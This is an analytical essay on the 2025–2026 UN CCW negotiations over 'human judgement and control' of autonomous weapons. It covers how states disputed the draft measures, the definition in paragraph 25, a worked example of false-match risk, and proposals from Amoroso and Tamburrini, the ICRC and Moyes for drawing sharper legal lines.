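The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts at first settled on neither word. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which SIPRI reprinted in its yearbook. One holds that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Another calls for "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at different stages of a weapon's life, to ensure that the weapon's use is lawful. *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, noted that the experts' final report that year did not refer to human control. Russia and the United States had objected to such references, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block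 concrete measures*.

"Interaction" is a much weaker word. Looking at a screen or installing a software update counts as interaction, so it is hard to imagine a weapon that fails the test. The one lasting part of the principle was its guidance that governments should consider the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon as a whole when they decide how much interaction is enough. Almost the same list of factors was under discussion in September 2026.

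China has preferred the word "control" and combined it with a very narrow idea of what to ban. In a working paper for the CCW in 2022, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn on their own, in ways that go beyond what people expect.

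A weapon apparently has to have all five to count as unacceptable, so almost any limit on its targets would exclude it. "Acceptable" weapons always remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. The radar hunter isn't unacceptable, because it attacks only one kind of transmitter and does not learn, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it in flight.

By 2023 the experts had begun to list practical limits instead of looking for a better adjective. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that their report that year dealt with limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of an operation. The working draft that followed joined the two disputed nouns in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The meaning of the phrase depended heavily on "context-appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW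 Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions that the Chair put to delegations in 2025. One was whether the term accepts that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and attacks a target. A government that answers yes has accepted judgement made in advance, at least for some weapons.

Even so, some governments found the phrase too demanding, while others found it too weak. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharp divisions at the Group's March 2026 session, where several states wanted binding language requiring such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life.

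### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 states that human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. States "should" ensure it through five measures "inter alia", so other measures may also count. The list is more useful than the general requirement because one can check a weapon against it. Agreement on all of this was only provisional.

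The first measure places the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human in that chain must assess the legal obligations, especially concerning the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, and must give due regard to ethical considerations. The commander of the radar-hunting munition can assess the effects of these functions before launch, without knowing which radar it will find.

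The second measure comes nearest to a definition of control. Those responsible for using the weapon must be able to "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the scale of the operation. Scale covers the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own. The radar hunter is limited in all four ways: one type of transmitter, thirty minutes, ten kilometres and a single warhead. But the draft contains no figures, so thirty hours and a thousand kilometres would also count as limits. Ruling them out depends on the word "adequately", and armies will disagree about what is adequate.

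Under the third measure, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This addresses the learning machines that worried Matthias. A munition with a fixed target profile meets the requirement, but a weapon that detected a change in the enemy's frequency would need a person's approval before rewriting its own profile.

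Under the fourth measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has some mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Because of the "or", the self-destruct timer on the radar hunter near the village is enough to satisfy the draft's measure, although Boulanin and colleagues wanted somebody to be able to stop the weapon.

The last measure keeps the weapon within a defined perimeter and restricts its targets to "military objects", to reduce the likely harm to civilians. The perimeter partly repeats the geographical limit in the second measure. The restriction on targets adds more, but it still allows targets that are military only because of their use, such as a school that houses troops.

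So the radar hunter easily meets four of the measures, and also the second if the commander has good information about the farmland. The draft therefore allows a person to exercise all control beforehand, provided the limits are tight enough. The Group had still not decided how tight the limits must be when it met for its final session on 31 August 2026.

### Which word the adjective belongs to

For that session the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". In the older phrase "human" describes both nouns, but in the newer one it clearly describes only the judgment, so a reader may wonder who or what exercises the control. To address this, the Chair added that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly, provided that they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the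 weapon's use will comply with IHL.

Delegations debated the change on 1 September, and a machine-made transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records their reasons.

Israel supported the new word order. It had objected to the old phrase because coupling the two words suggests that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom reached the same wording for a different reason. It argued that armed forces control what they do through many mechanisms, some governing people and others equipment, and that only some of these are human. In its view, the legal judgment about the expected effects of an attack must be human, and measures of control then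 put that judgment into practice. Singapore also thought the change went in the right direction.

Pakistan replied that only humans take these measures. People draw the boundary, limit the time, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off, so dropping "human" from "control" suggests that a machine might control itself. In the same debate, Finland said that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack at any point, even after humans had lost the chance to do so. Such a feature might well save lives, but it would still be control by software, which Pakistan did not want the phrase to cover.

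Panama defended human control because investigators need it to establish who is legally responsible for an unlawful attack. It preferred the original text but would accept the new one with Ireland's proposed addition. Bangladesh supported the general direction of the paragraphs but worried that the word "indirectly" might let human involvement become remote or procedural. It wanted people to judge the circumstances and expected effects of the attack rather than make a general legal assessment. Belgium pointed out that "human judgement and control" was already a concession by states, including Belgium, that had first asked for meaningful human control.

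China supported human control as the core of the provision and was willing to return to the original phrase. It then asked the Chair to remove the scale, duration and geographical scope of an operation from the measures, leaving only the types of targets. It also proposed building in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". Evidently, we can learn little from a government's support for the word "control" about how much control it would accept in practice.

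### When the judgment has to take effect

The Chair's added sentence caused more trouble than the word order. Pakistan noticed that the word "provided" turned the human determination into a sufficient condition. A state that decided beforehand, in good faith, that an attack would be lawful would satisfy the paragraph even if it had no means of constraining the weapon. Norway made a related objection based on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on precautions. The duty of constant care in that article may require an attacker to reassess when circumstances change, so a determination made before activation will not always be enough.

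Israel disliked the same clause for the opposite reason, because it might require a human determination for every use of a weapon. Israel said that the law does not demand this and that it would contradict the idea of indirect control. It asked for a paragraph about the lawful outcome that did not prescribe how decisions are made.

Ireland's alternative did not require control to be constant or direct. It mainly required people to make the necessary legal judgments and remain able to act on them throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore considered this unworkable. It argued that no person can usefully intervene when an air-defence system has seconds to deal with an incoming threat, and that requiring constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return.

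Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control. On its reading, whenever the law calls for a judgment, the people responsible must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. Singapore's air-defence gun probably meets this requirement, because a few seconds leave little time for the facts to change enough to require a new judgment. The radar-hunting munition is less likely to meet it. If the enemy crew surrenders in the twentieth minute, the law requires the commander to stop the attack, but the commander cannot. Norway's reading therefore seems to rule out launching the munition unless the commander has good reason to expect that nothing like this could happen in half an hour. The disagreement was mainly about weapons that search for a long time, although the delegates who objected to Ireland's text used fast-acting weapons as their examples.

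The United States recognised the concern about a long gap between the judgment and the strike, and proposed a new measure under which people would monitor the weapon and redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". An army that had fitted its munition with a data link would have to use it when the law required. It is less clear whether an army that had left out the link to save money could plead that intervention was not feasible.

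The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law already requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack by anticipating, directing and limiting them. But it shared New Zealand's concern that people must put compliance into practice as well as make the legal determination.

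### Duties or a list of options

Delegations also argued over the words that introduced the measures, because the measures cannot be used as a test if states may choose which ones to apply. By September, the perimeter was no longer a separate measure and remained only as geographical scope, and the Chair had proposed deleting the number of engagements from the list.

The ICRC held that every measure applied to every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. It pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time and reflect what armies already do, and argued that treating such a modest minimum as optional would make it meaningless. It also wanted the text to restore the reference to the number of engagements and the restriction to targets that are military by their nature, since an object that is military only because of its use or location may have become civilian again by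 the time the weapon strikes it.

Bangladesh wanted clear obligations and complained that phrases such as "include" and "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. Panama asked for an opening line that kept the measures compulsory.

Israel read the list as practical tools that an army may use in particular circumstances, and proposed introducing it with "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and Australia said it could not support a text requiring them in all circumstances. The United Kingdom spoke that day about how the paragraphs fitted together and left the details of the measures aside.

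The US position was more demanding than its reputation as an opponent of rules suggests. It held that three measures are always necessary: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. Feasibility affects how thoroughly an army can carry out these measures, but does not excuse it from doing so. The US found the word "can" too weak in the second of the Chair's measures, because the law requires more than the ability to limit harm. But it considered deactivation and intervention sometimes infeasible, and it objected on practical and legal grounds to the rule against weapons changing their own mission parameters. Commanders must follow the three obligatory measures with any weapon, while the measures the US wanted to qualify or change deal more directly with what autonomy adds.

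Norway accepted that "scale of operation" covers the number of engagements, but wanted it mentioned explicitly, because making people authorise the weapon again after a fixed number of attacks keeps the results in line with what they intended. Of all the limits in the drafts, this was the closest to Article 36's demand for a fresh human decision on each attack. Deleting it changes nothing for the radar hunter, but for a reusable drone that could strike twenty or a hundred transmitters in an afternoon, it removes the only explicit reference to how many times the drone may attack before anyone looks at the results.

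Norway nevertheless liked the Chair's introduction to the list because it left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Pakistan would have preferred to make them mandatory but would accept the wording as long as nobody expressly made them optional.

### The text of 4 September

The Chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September and went through the changes in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons, because some delegations would not accept "shall", which belongs in treaties, and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He had split one measure in two to give its opening more weight. The limit on what a weapon may change in its own mission now applied to "material" changes, a word he thought clearer than "substantially".

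Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against cutting it further. South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood. The United States called the approach balanced but said the text still had to describe the law correctly. But by the next day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the United States and Russia had made agreement doubtful.

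On the evening of 4 September the Chair proposed that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and reconvene at half past seven. The Group then adopted its final report by consensus. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) dates the agreement to that night and described it as an agreement among 128 states on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

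Two people with opposite reasons for describing the report give the clearest accounts of what the Group kept and cut. Presenting it to diplomats a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair called the result monumental. He said that it required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, specified how people exercise them, and included relevant measures, so the inverted phrase had survived.

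Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the same requirement but considered the report significantly watered down, and blamed states including Russia and the United States. The final version, it reported, had lost the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope had also shrunk from all international law to IHL alone. (The Chair's formula is slightly wider than that, and Norway had thought a very similar American proposal amounted to much the same as the original.)

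Roff and Moyes's account of control, described in the previous section, began with technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable. The Group dropped "predictable" and "reliable", although by the Chair's account it kept a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. With design and development removed, the report is also more about commanders and less about the software developers whom the Just Security essay counts among those exercising judgement.

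In a statement before the adoption, which the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, Turkey said it joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It interpreted "must" in the text as requiring only what each state's existing obligations already require. Those obligations are narrower for Turkey than for most states because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Turkey listed six paragraphs that contained "must" and said there could be others. The paragraph with the control measures was not on its list. Australia and Israel had said earlier in the week that control and judgment are means of complying with IHL and not a separate rule.

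Belgium had feared that the paragraphs might merely restate international humanitarian law. That fear is only partly justified, because the Group had never before agreed on such a detailed explanation of how people exercise control over these weapons. Still, governments that consider the measures obligatory and governments that consider them examples both accepted the text without having to change their positions.

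### Two more years

The experts had only recommended that the CCW's parties endorse their text and decide what to do next. The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed before the conference to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of the year.

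They had majority support. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, which counts all countries that favour some kind of binding instrument, put supporters at 130 and opponents at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution that the ICRC described as calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

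The CCW works by consensus, so those numbers were not enough to settle the matter. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference and refused at the end to accept the word "negotiate". The United States also opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

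On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The experts will also recommend its legal status, and a binding protocol is still possible. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and stressed that a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had been watered down.

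Nakamitsu has a point, since a mandate to elaborate an instrument goes further than another mandate to discuss its elements. But a text the experts complete by 2028 would not yet be law. Løvold noted that a future CCW meeting would still have to adopt it as a binding protocol, and any one party could block it there.

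## Why some weapons are neither clearly controlled nor clearly uncontrolled

Arguments about human control often confuse whether a weapon is autonomous with whether people control it well enough. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. The Phalanx is autonomous when it fires without approval, but few people worry about it on the open sea with an alert crew beside it. Sparrow's fighter pilot is not using an autonomous weapon, yet the pilot's control over the attack is doubtful if software has mislabelled the target. Both questions have unclear cases, but for different reasons.

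### Which weapons count as autonomous

Paragraph 25 of the experts' report of September 2026 describes an autonomous weapon, in essence, as any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The experts treat this as a working characterisation, not a legal definition. Shortly before they adopted it, the Chair put their understanding of it on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that only a system's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for or its main function.

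Some governments wanted a narrower test. The United Nations transcript of 31 August records that India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to", and that Ireland thought this would open a loophole. Czechia asked the Group not to include missile defences and similar systems that must react within seconds. A test based on what a weapon can do includes those defences, whatever their owners built them for. This has little effect on the owners, because paragraph 25 only sets which weapons the rest of the text applies to and bans nothing by itself.

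A weapon still falls outside the paragraph if, before an attack, the people who plan, decide on or carry it out determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets". The Chair gave the example of a particular formation that those people have identified. A class of targets within which the system itself works out which objects to attack does not count as a specific group. Programming the weapon with the characteristics of possible targets is not enough either.

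Norway had given more concrete examples on 1 September, in another United Nations transcript. An operator who picks out an enemy vehicle by its licence plate has determined a specific target. An operator who picks out a convoy of tanks on a certain road has determined a specific group, even without choosing any individual tank, because the tanks share a place and a time. An operator who specifies only "enemy vehicles" has determined just a class. Norway also thought that a weapon sent after three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield would still count as autonomous, since the three do not form a group. This is strange, because a person has chosen each of the three fighters but no one has chosen the individual tanks in the convoy.

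Bangladesh wanted the text to read "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every member. The Chair refused because this would make the word "group" redundant. Under his version, a person can choose a convoy and let the weapon select which tank in it to attack. The wording doesn't settle what happens if a civilian fuel lorry joins the convoy after launch.

The lorry raises the problem of time. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels, and backed a Brazilian proposal to take this into account. The Chair then suggested that people should also have to determine "the moment of engagement", to address weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target, regardless of when the strike comes.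 China pointed out that armies have had passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can fix in advance when one will go off. Singapore added that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack either, because the weather and the enemy both change, so people can only take the expected circumstances into account. The Chair's statement on 4 September covered capability and groups but not timing.

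The radar-hunting munition from the earlier sections is harder to classify than it looked, because the paragraph includes weapons based on what they can do but excludes them based on how people use them in a given attack. If the commander sends the munition after any transmitter of the right type in ten kilometres of farmland, it is plainly autonomous. If a scout has found one battery and the commander sends the munition after that battery, the commander has determined a specific target, and the munition seems to fall outside the paragraph. Yet the munition and its software are the same in both cases, and it would dive just as readily on a different transmitter.

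The United States has drawn a similar line since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US policy sorts weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. It places "semi-autonomous" weapons between remotely operated and autonomous ones. These weapons, which include "fire and forget" missiles, engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The current directive, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), describes such a weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only those targets. The American category therefore depends on intention, which the CCW experts declined to use as a test. The category matters in practice because semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need the special approval from senior officials that autonomous ones do.

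The physicist Mark Gubrud criticised the category of semi-autonomous weapons in *Semi-autonomous and on Their Own* (2015), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Suppose a crew launches a missile at an enemy ship beyond the horizon. When the missile arrives, the ship has moved and there are others nearby, so the missile has to search, compare what it finds with its stored data, and settle on one. Gubrud argues that this is selecting a target, whatever ship the crew had in mind, and that a policy calling it semi-autonomous lets an army develop and field most of the technology of autonomous weapons under a milder name.

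One can reply that the crew made a judgement about a particular ship, whereas a commander who only sets the boundaries of an area does not. On this view, a missile that hits the wrong ship has made a recognition error, and older weapons also hit the wrong thing. The reply is fair when no other ships are nearby, but it gets weaker with every additional vessel the missile has to rule out, until the crew's choice is little more than a description for the missile to match. Gubrud's criticism therefore also applies to paragraph 25, at least for a weapon that loses track of its chosen target and has to find it again.

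Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the wording of the definition. Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It* that delegates spent the last day of their September 2025 session on the ICRC's proposed wording for the functions that make a weapon autonomous. They had dropped "identify" that May and restored it in December. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select "or" engage targets without further intervention, while the experts' text has "and". With "or", a weapon that recognises targets automatically but leaves every other step to its crew could count as autonomous.

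Sari thinks the debate over verbs mistakenly treats selection as a single act that either a person or a machine performs. In NATO's procedure, selection is a series of filters, from political guidance on what kinds of target to consider down to a last confirmation before firing. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people choose the class of targets, build the target profile and set how confident a match must be, and the weapon does the rest. If Sari is right, we learn little about whether people control a weapon enough by classifying it as autonomous, and we have to examine directly how the work is divided between them.

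### One launch, three search areas

Control over a weapon comes in degrees, and a simple invented case shows how smoothly it can drain away.

An army launches a munition to find and destroy military vehicles in open country. The army's intelligence is wrong, and the area has no military vehicles, but it does have three civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The munition examines each vehicle once and has a 0.2% chance of mistaking it for a target, independently of the others. It attacks the first vehicle it identifies as a target.

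The chance that it correctly ignores one vehicle is 0.998, and the chance that it ignores all of them is 0.998 multiplied by itself once for every vehicle in the area. For a search area of A square kilometres,

chance of at least one false match = 1 − 0.998^(3A)

| Search area | Civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 square km | 6 | about 1% |
| 50 square km | 150 | about 26% |
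| 200 square km | 600 | about 70% |

The commander's act and the munition's accuracy are the same whatever the size of the attack area. Most people would probably say that the commander controls the attack over two square kilometres, and few would say so over two hundred. But there is no clear point at which control ends. Enlarging the area from 17 to 18 square kilometres raises the chance of a false match from 9.7% to 10.2%, and it would be odd if that increase made a controlled weapon uncontrolled.

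Writing a fixed area limit into a treaty would not help much either. A town might have 300 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, so searching two square kilometres of it would cover 600 vehicles and carry the same 70% risk of a mistaken attack as searching two hundred square kilometres of countryside. A limit of ten square kilometres would allow the attack on the town but forbid a search of a larger area of empty desert. The risk also depends on the sensor. If the munition mistook one vehicle in 5,000 for a target instead of one in 500, the risk over two hundred square kilometres would fall to about 11%. A longer search raises the risk because new vehicles keep driving in. The number of warheads matters too. A single munition can make only one such mistake, while a reusable drone with the original sensor would make 1.2 on average over the same two hundred square kilometres.

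Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, because real recognition software tends to fail for specific reasons. It might misidentify one model of farm lorry, for example, because the engine is in an unusual place. A commander who knows this can find out whether any farmer nearby owns one, while a commander who knows only the figure of 0.2% can only shrink the area or decide not to use the weapon. Both face the same average risk, but the one who knows the cause has more control. Matthias had a similar point in mind when he denied that statistics restore control over a learning machine.

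Gunners also work with known error rates, but their errors are scattered around a point that somebody picked, and somebody can look at what is there. The munition's error could fall on any of 600 vehicles that nobody has looked at.

### Trade-offs, disputes and secrets

Human control has several dimensions, so states can't simply rank weapons by it and negotiate a cut-off. For example, the same munition could be used in two different attacks. In the first, it searches fifty square kilometres while an operator watches its video and can call it off. In the second, there is no data link, but a scout has just checked the ground and the munition searches two square kilometres for five minutes. The operator in the first attack can prevent a mistake if the picture is clear and there is time to react. The commander in the second, who relied on the scout, can't prevent a mistake after launch but has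 much less reason to expect one. It is therefore unclear which attack is under more human control.

Minutes of supervision cannot be converted into square kilometres of operating area. One could invent a combined score, but an army could then use excellent training to make up for having no geographical limit. Setting a minimum for each dimension prevents this, but a weapon that narrowly misses one minimum then fails even if it does very well on all the others.

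Some disputes would remain even if everyone knew every fact about a weapon, because the parties disagree about what people have to control. The clearest recent example concerns the duty to verify a target. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable it is, decide the target's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be struck is in fact that target. The last task concerns a particular object. Even if mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, the attacker must still establish whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a civilian van.

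When a weapon chooses its own target, nobody can finish the fourth task before launch because there is no particular target to confirm yet. Sari concludes that the weapon has to do it. The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. On this view, because no one intervenes after activation, the people activating the weapon must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its run, will be lawful. Sari objects that this requirement, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, although the ICRC wants to prohibit only some of them. Sari would let an army delegate a verification task if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it was performed.

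The ICRC's position is more coherent than Sari allows. On a stretch of sea that contains only warships, a commander can judge beforehand that anything matching the profile will be a lawful target, and the weapon then only does the matching. Few places are like that, so the position allows few uses of such weapons, and the ICRC may be content with that. The munition in the example clearly fails the ICRC's test over fifty square kilometres with 150 civilian vehicles. Sari's test would depend on whether an error rate of 0.2% is good enough there and whether the operator knew that rate.

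Weapons are harder for outsiders to judge because they rarely know how an army used them. Anews noted that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Wreckage may show what a munition was able to do, but not whether an operator had picked the target or only drawn a box on a map. If the munition has both modes, the operator may have chosen between them with one setting on a screen. Paragraph 25 makes judging partly easier and partly harder, because an expert can test a captured weapon for its capabilities, but only the army's own records show whether somebody had determined a specific group of targets.

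The crew may therefore know whether an attack was under meaningful human control when nobody else can tell. The remedy is disclosure rather than a more precise standard, because outsiders lack the information they need to apply the standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini have called for any treaty to include duties of transparency and verification, whereas Russia insists that states choose their own methods of control.

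### Whether the vagueness is a defect

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof gave a qualified defence of the phrase's vagueness. She accepted that its supporters had not agreed on what it required, but thought some imprecision useful in a standard meant to regulate new technology by international agreement. States can accept the principle before they settle the details, and can adjust the details as the technology changes.

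Crootof worried that a vague new standard might weaken existing law. A government could declare that it had meaningful control over a weapon and treat the question as settled, even if the weapon could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Crootof therefore argued that, whatever else the phrase comes to mean, states must interpret it consistently with the protections that humanitarian law already gives. This minimum rules out the most cynical readings, but it doesn't settle how to judge the weapons that meet it, which are the ones governments now argue about.

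Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set off. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and someone has to work out after an accident what it required. Rules are easier to follow and check, but they also forbid some harmless conduct, permit some harmful conduct, and encourage people to design things that only just comply. The comparison between the town and the desert is a good argument for a standard, because any single limit on the search area would be wrong nearly everywhere.

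Sari also argues that machines may take over tasks that operators perform today, so a formula that fits the present division of work will soon be outdated. Shortly before the experts' last session, Sari advised them to leave "context-appropriate" judgement and control undefined if they couldn't agree on the detail, because a shallow definition would be worse than none. Austria, by contrast, told the meeting that prepared the November conference that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law, according to the United Nations transcript.

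Defenders of an open standard often cite proportionality, a rule that armies apply and nobody proposes to scrap, although it has no formula for "excessive" harm. Courts have also made other open-ended duties workable. Sari recounts that the appeal judges in the Karadžić case asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available.

The comparison with proportionality helps the defenders less than they think, because proportionality at least specifies the two things to compare, while "meaningful" doesn't specify what the control must be enough for. If it must be enough to obey the law of war, the standard adds little to that law. If it must be enough for somebody to be answerable, we first need an account of when people are answerable. Someone must also interpret and apply the standard after an attack, but tribunals rarely examine individual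 attacks, and the army that fired the weapon holds most of the evidence about how it chose its target.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that working out the content of a law in advance takes a lot of work, so it is most worth doing when the same situation will recur often. An officer's decision about a particular valley comes up once. The decision to build a munition without a data link is also made once, but it applies to all ten thousand munitions the factory makes, and the engineers need to know whether the law allows this before they start. So vagueness seems tolerable in requirements about judging a particular place and moment, but much harder to defend in requirements about what a weapon must or must not be able to do.

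### Three ways to draw a sharper line

The strictest of the proposals comes from the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, complained in 2019 that the requirement of meaningful human control was little more than an empty box, and they set out to fill it. They adapted a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

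1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks on the basis of a mission that people defined at activation, and nobody is involved after that.

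By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules that specify the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested level 3 for planned attacks on targets that people have already chosen, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. They would allow level 4 for purely defensive systems that shoot down shells and rockets. If a weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm, that is a reason to return it to level 1 or 2.

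Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, an army may not use the radar hunter unless states have agreed on an exception, because it works at level 5 and loiters. The same rule applies to the munition in the search example, whether it searches two square kilometres or two hundred. Critics will say that this forbids attacks that endanger almost nobody. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that exceptions are meant for such cases, and that the advantage of a default is that a weapon stays prohibited until states agree otherwise. A state that can now block a restriction by withholding consensus could, under their scheme, only block an exemption. It would be hard, though, to get armed states to accept the scheme.

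The scale also leaves borderline cases at the levels it permits. If software shows an officer a single suggested target beside a button marked "accept", it is unclear whether the officer has chosen the target, as level 2 requires, or only approved it. "Purely defensive" is also vague, since a system that guards a base may shoot down drones over a suburb or return fire at the place they came from. And an operator can meet a level's requirements without thinking. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognised this problem and called for training and for systems that explain their suggestions in terms people can understand, but conceded that such explanations were hard to get from neural networks.

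The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target human beings, and to restrict the rest. Anews reported that the ICRC repeated this call on the day the November conference ended. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on weapons that target people. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person.

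The ICRC's reasons are partly legal. It had difficulty imagining a realistic battle without a risk that such a weapon would attack civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also expected that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of the weapons once armies had them.

A ban of this kind is easy to apply to a sentry gun that fires at anything shaped like a human. It is harder to apply to a weapon that homes in on handheld radios, because the target profile describes a radio but a person is usually carrying it. The words "otherwise represents" may be meant to cover such weapons, though an army could argue that they don't. Similarly, a weapon that targets engines will sometimes select a motorcycle with a rider on it. The ICRC's wording still permits attacks on tanks, which have crews, so the ban depends on what the sensor is set to detect rather than on whether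 people are killed.

Unpredictability is a less definite test. The ICRC supported the draft report's rule against using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Using a weapon that rewrites its own target profile in flight would surely break that rule. The search over fifty square kilometres is harder to classify. If the army has tested its munition well, the commander can predict the risk of a false match precisely, at 26%, but not which vehicle the munition would hit. Whether that counts as anticipating the effects is the same question about partial control.

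The ICRC's further limit, to objects that are military by nature, would remove one source of error, but not others. The munition in the example already searched only for military vehicles, and it made mistakes because its sensors misidentified other objects as military vehicles.

Richard Moyes's 2019 discussion paper for Article 36 examines the gap between what a weapon is meant to attack and what it responds to. With an ordinary gun or bomb, Moyes observed, a person decides where and when force will land. An autonomous weapon applies force to whatever matches its target profile, which is the only description of a target that it has. Every profile captures some things that its designers meant to attack and some that they didn't. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off under anything heavier than about ten kilograms, so it responds to soldiers, farmers and goats alike. An anti-vehicle mine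 might need 150 kilograms to set it off, which excludes most people but not a civilian lorry.

Moyes proposed several rules about profiles. States could prohibit profiles that represent people, and profiles that change while the weapon is in use. They could require commanders to understand everything a profile may capture, including things nobody intends to hit. Where a profile captures both civilian and military objects, they could forbid its use in places where the two are mixed, or require the army to keep civilians out. Commanders would also have to assess an attack as if the weapon could not recognise and spare civilians. Moyes feared that a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detected an ambulance would make civilians responsible for looking like civilians, and might tempt armies to use it in places they would otherwise avoid.

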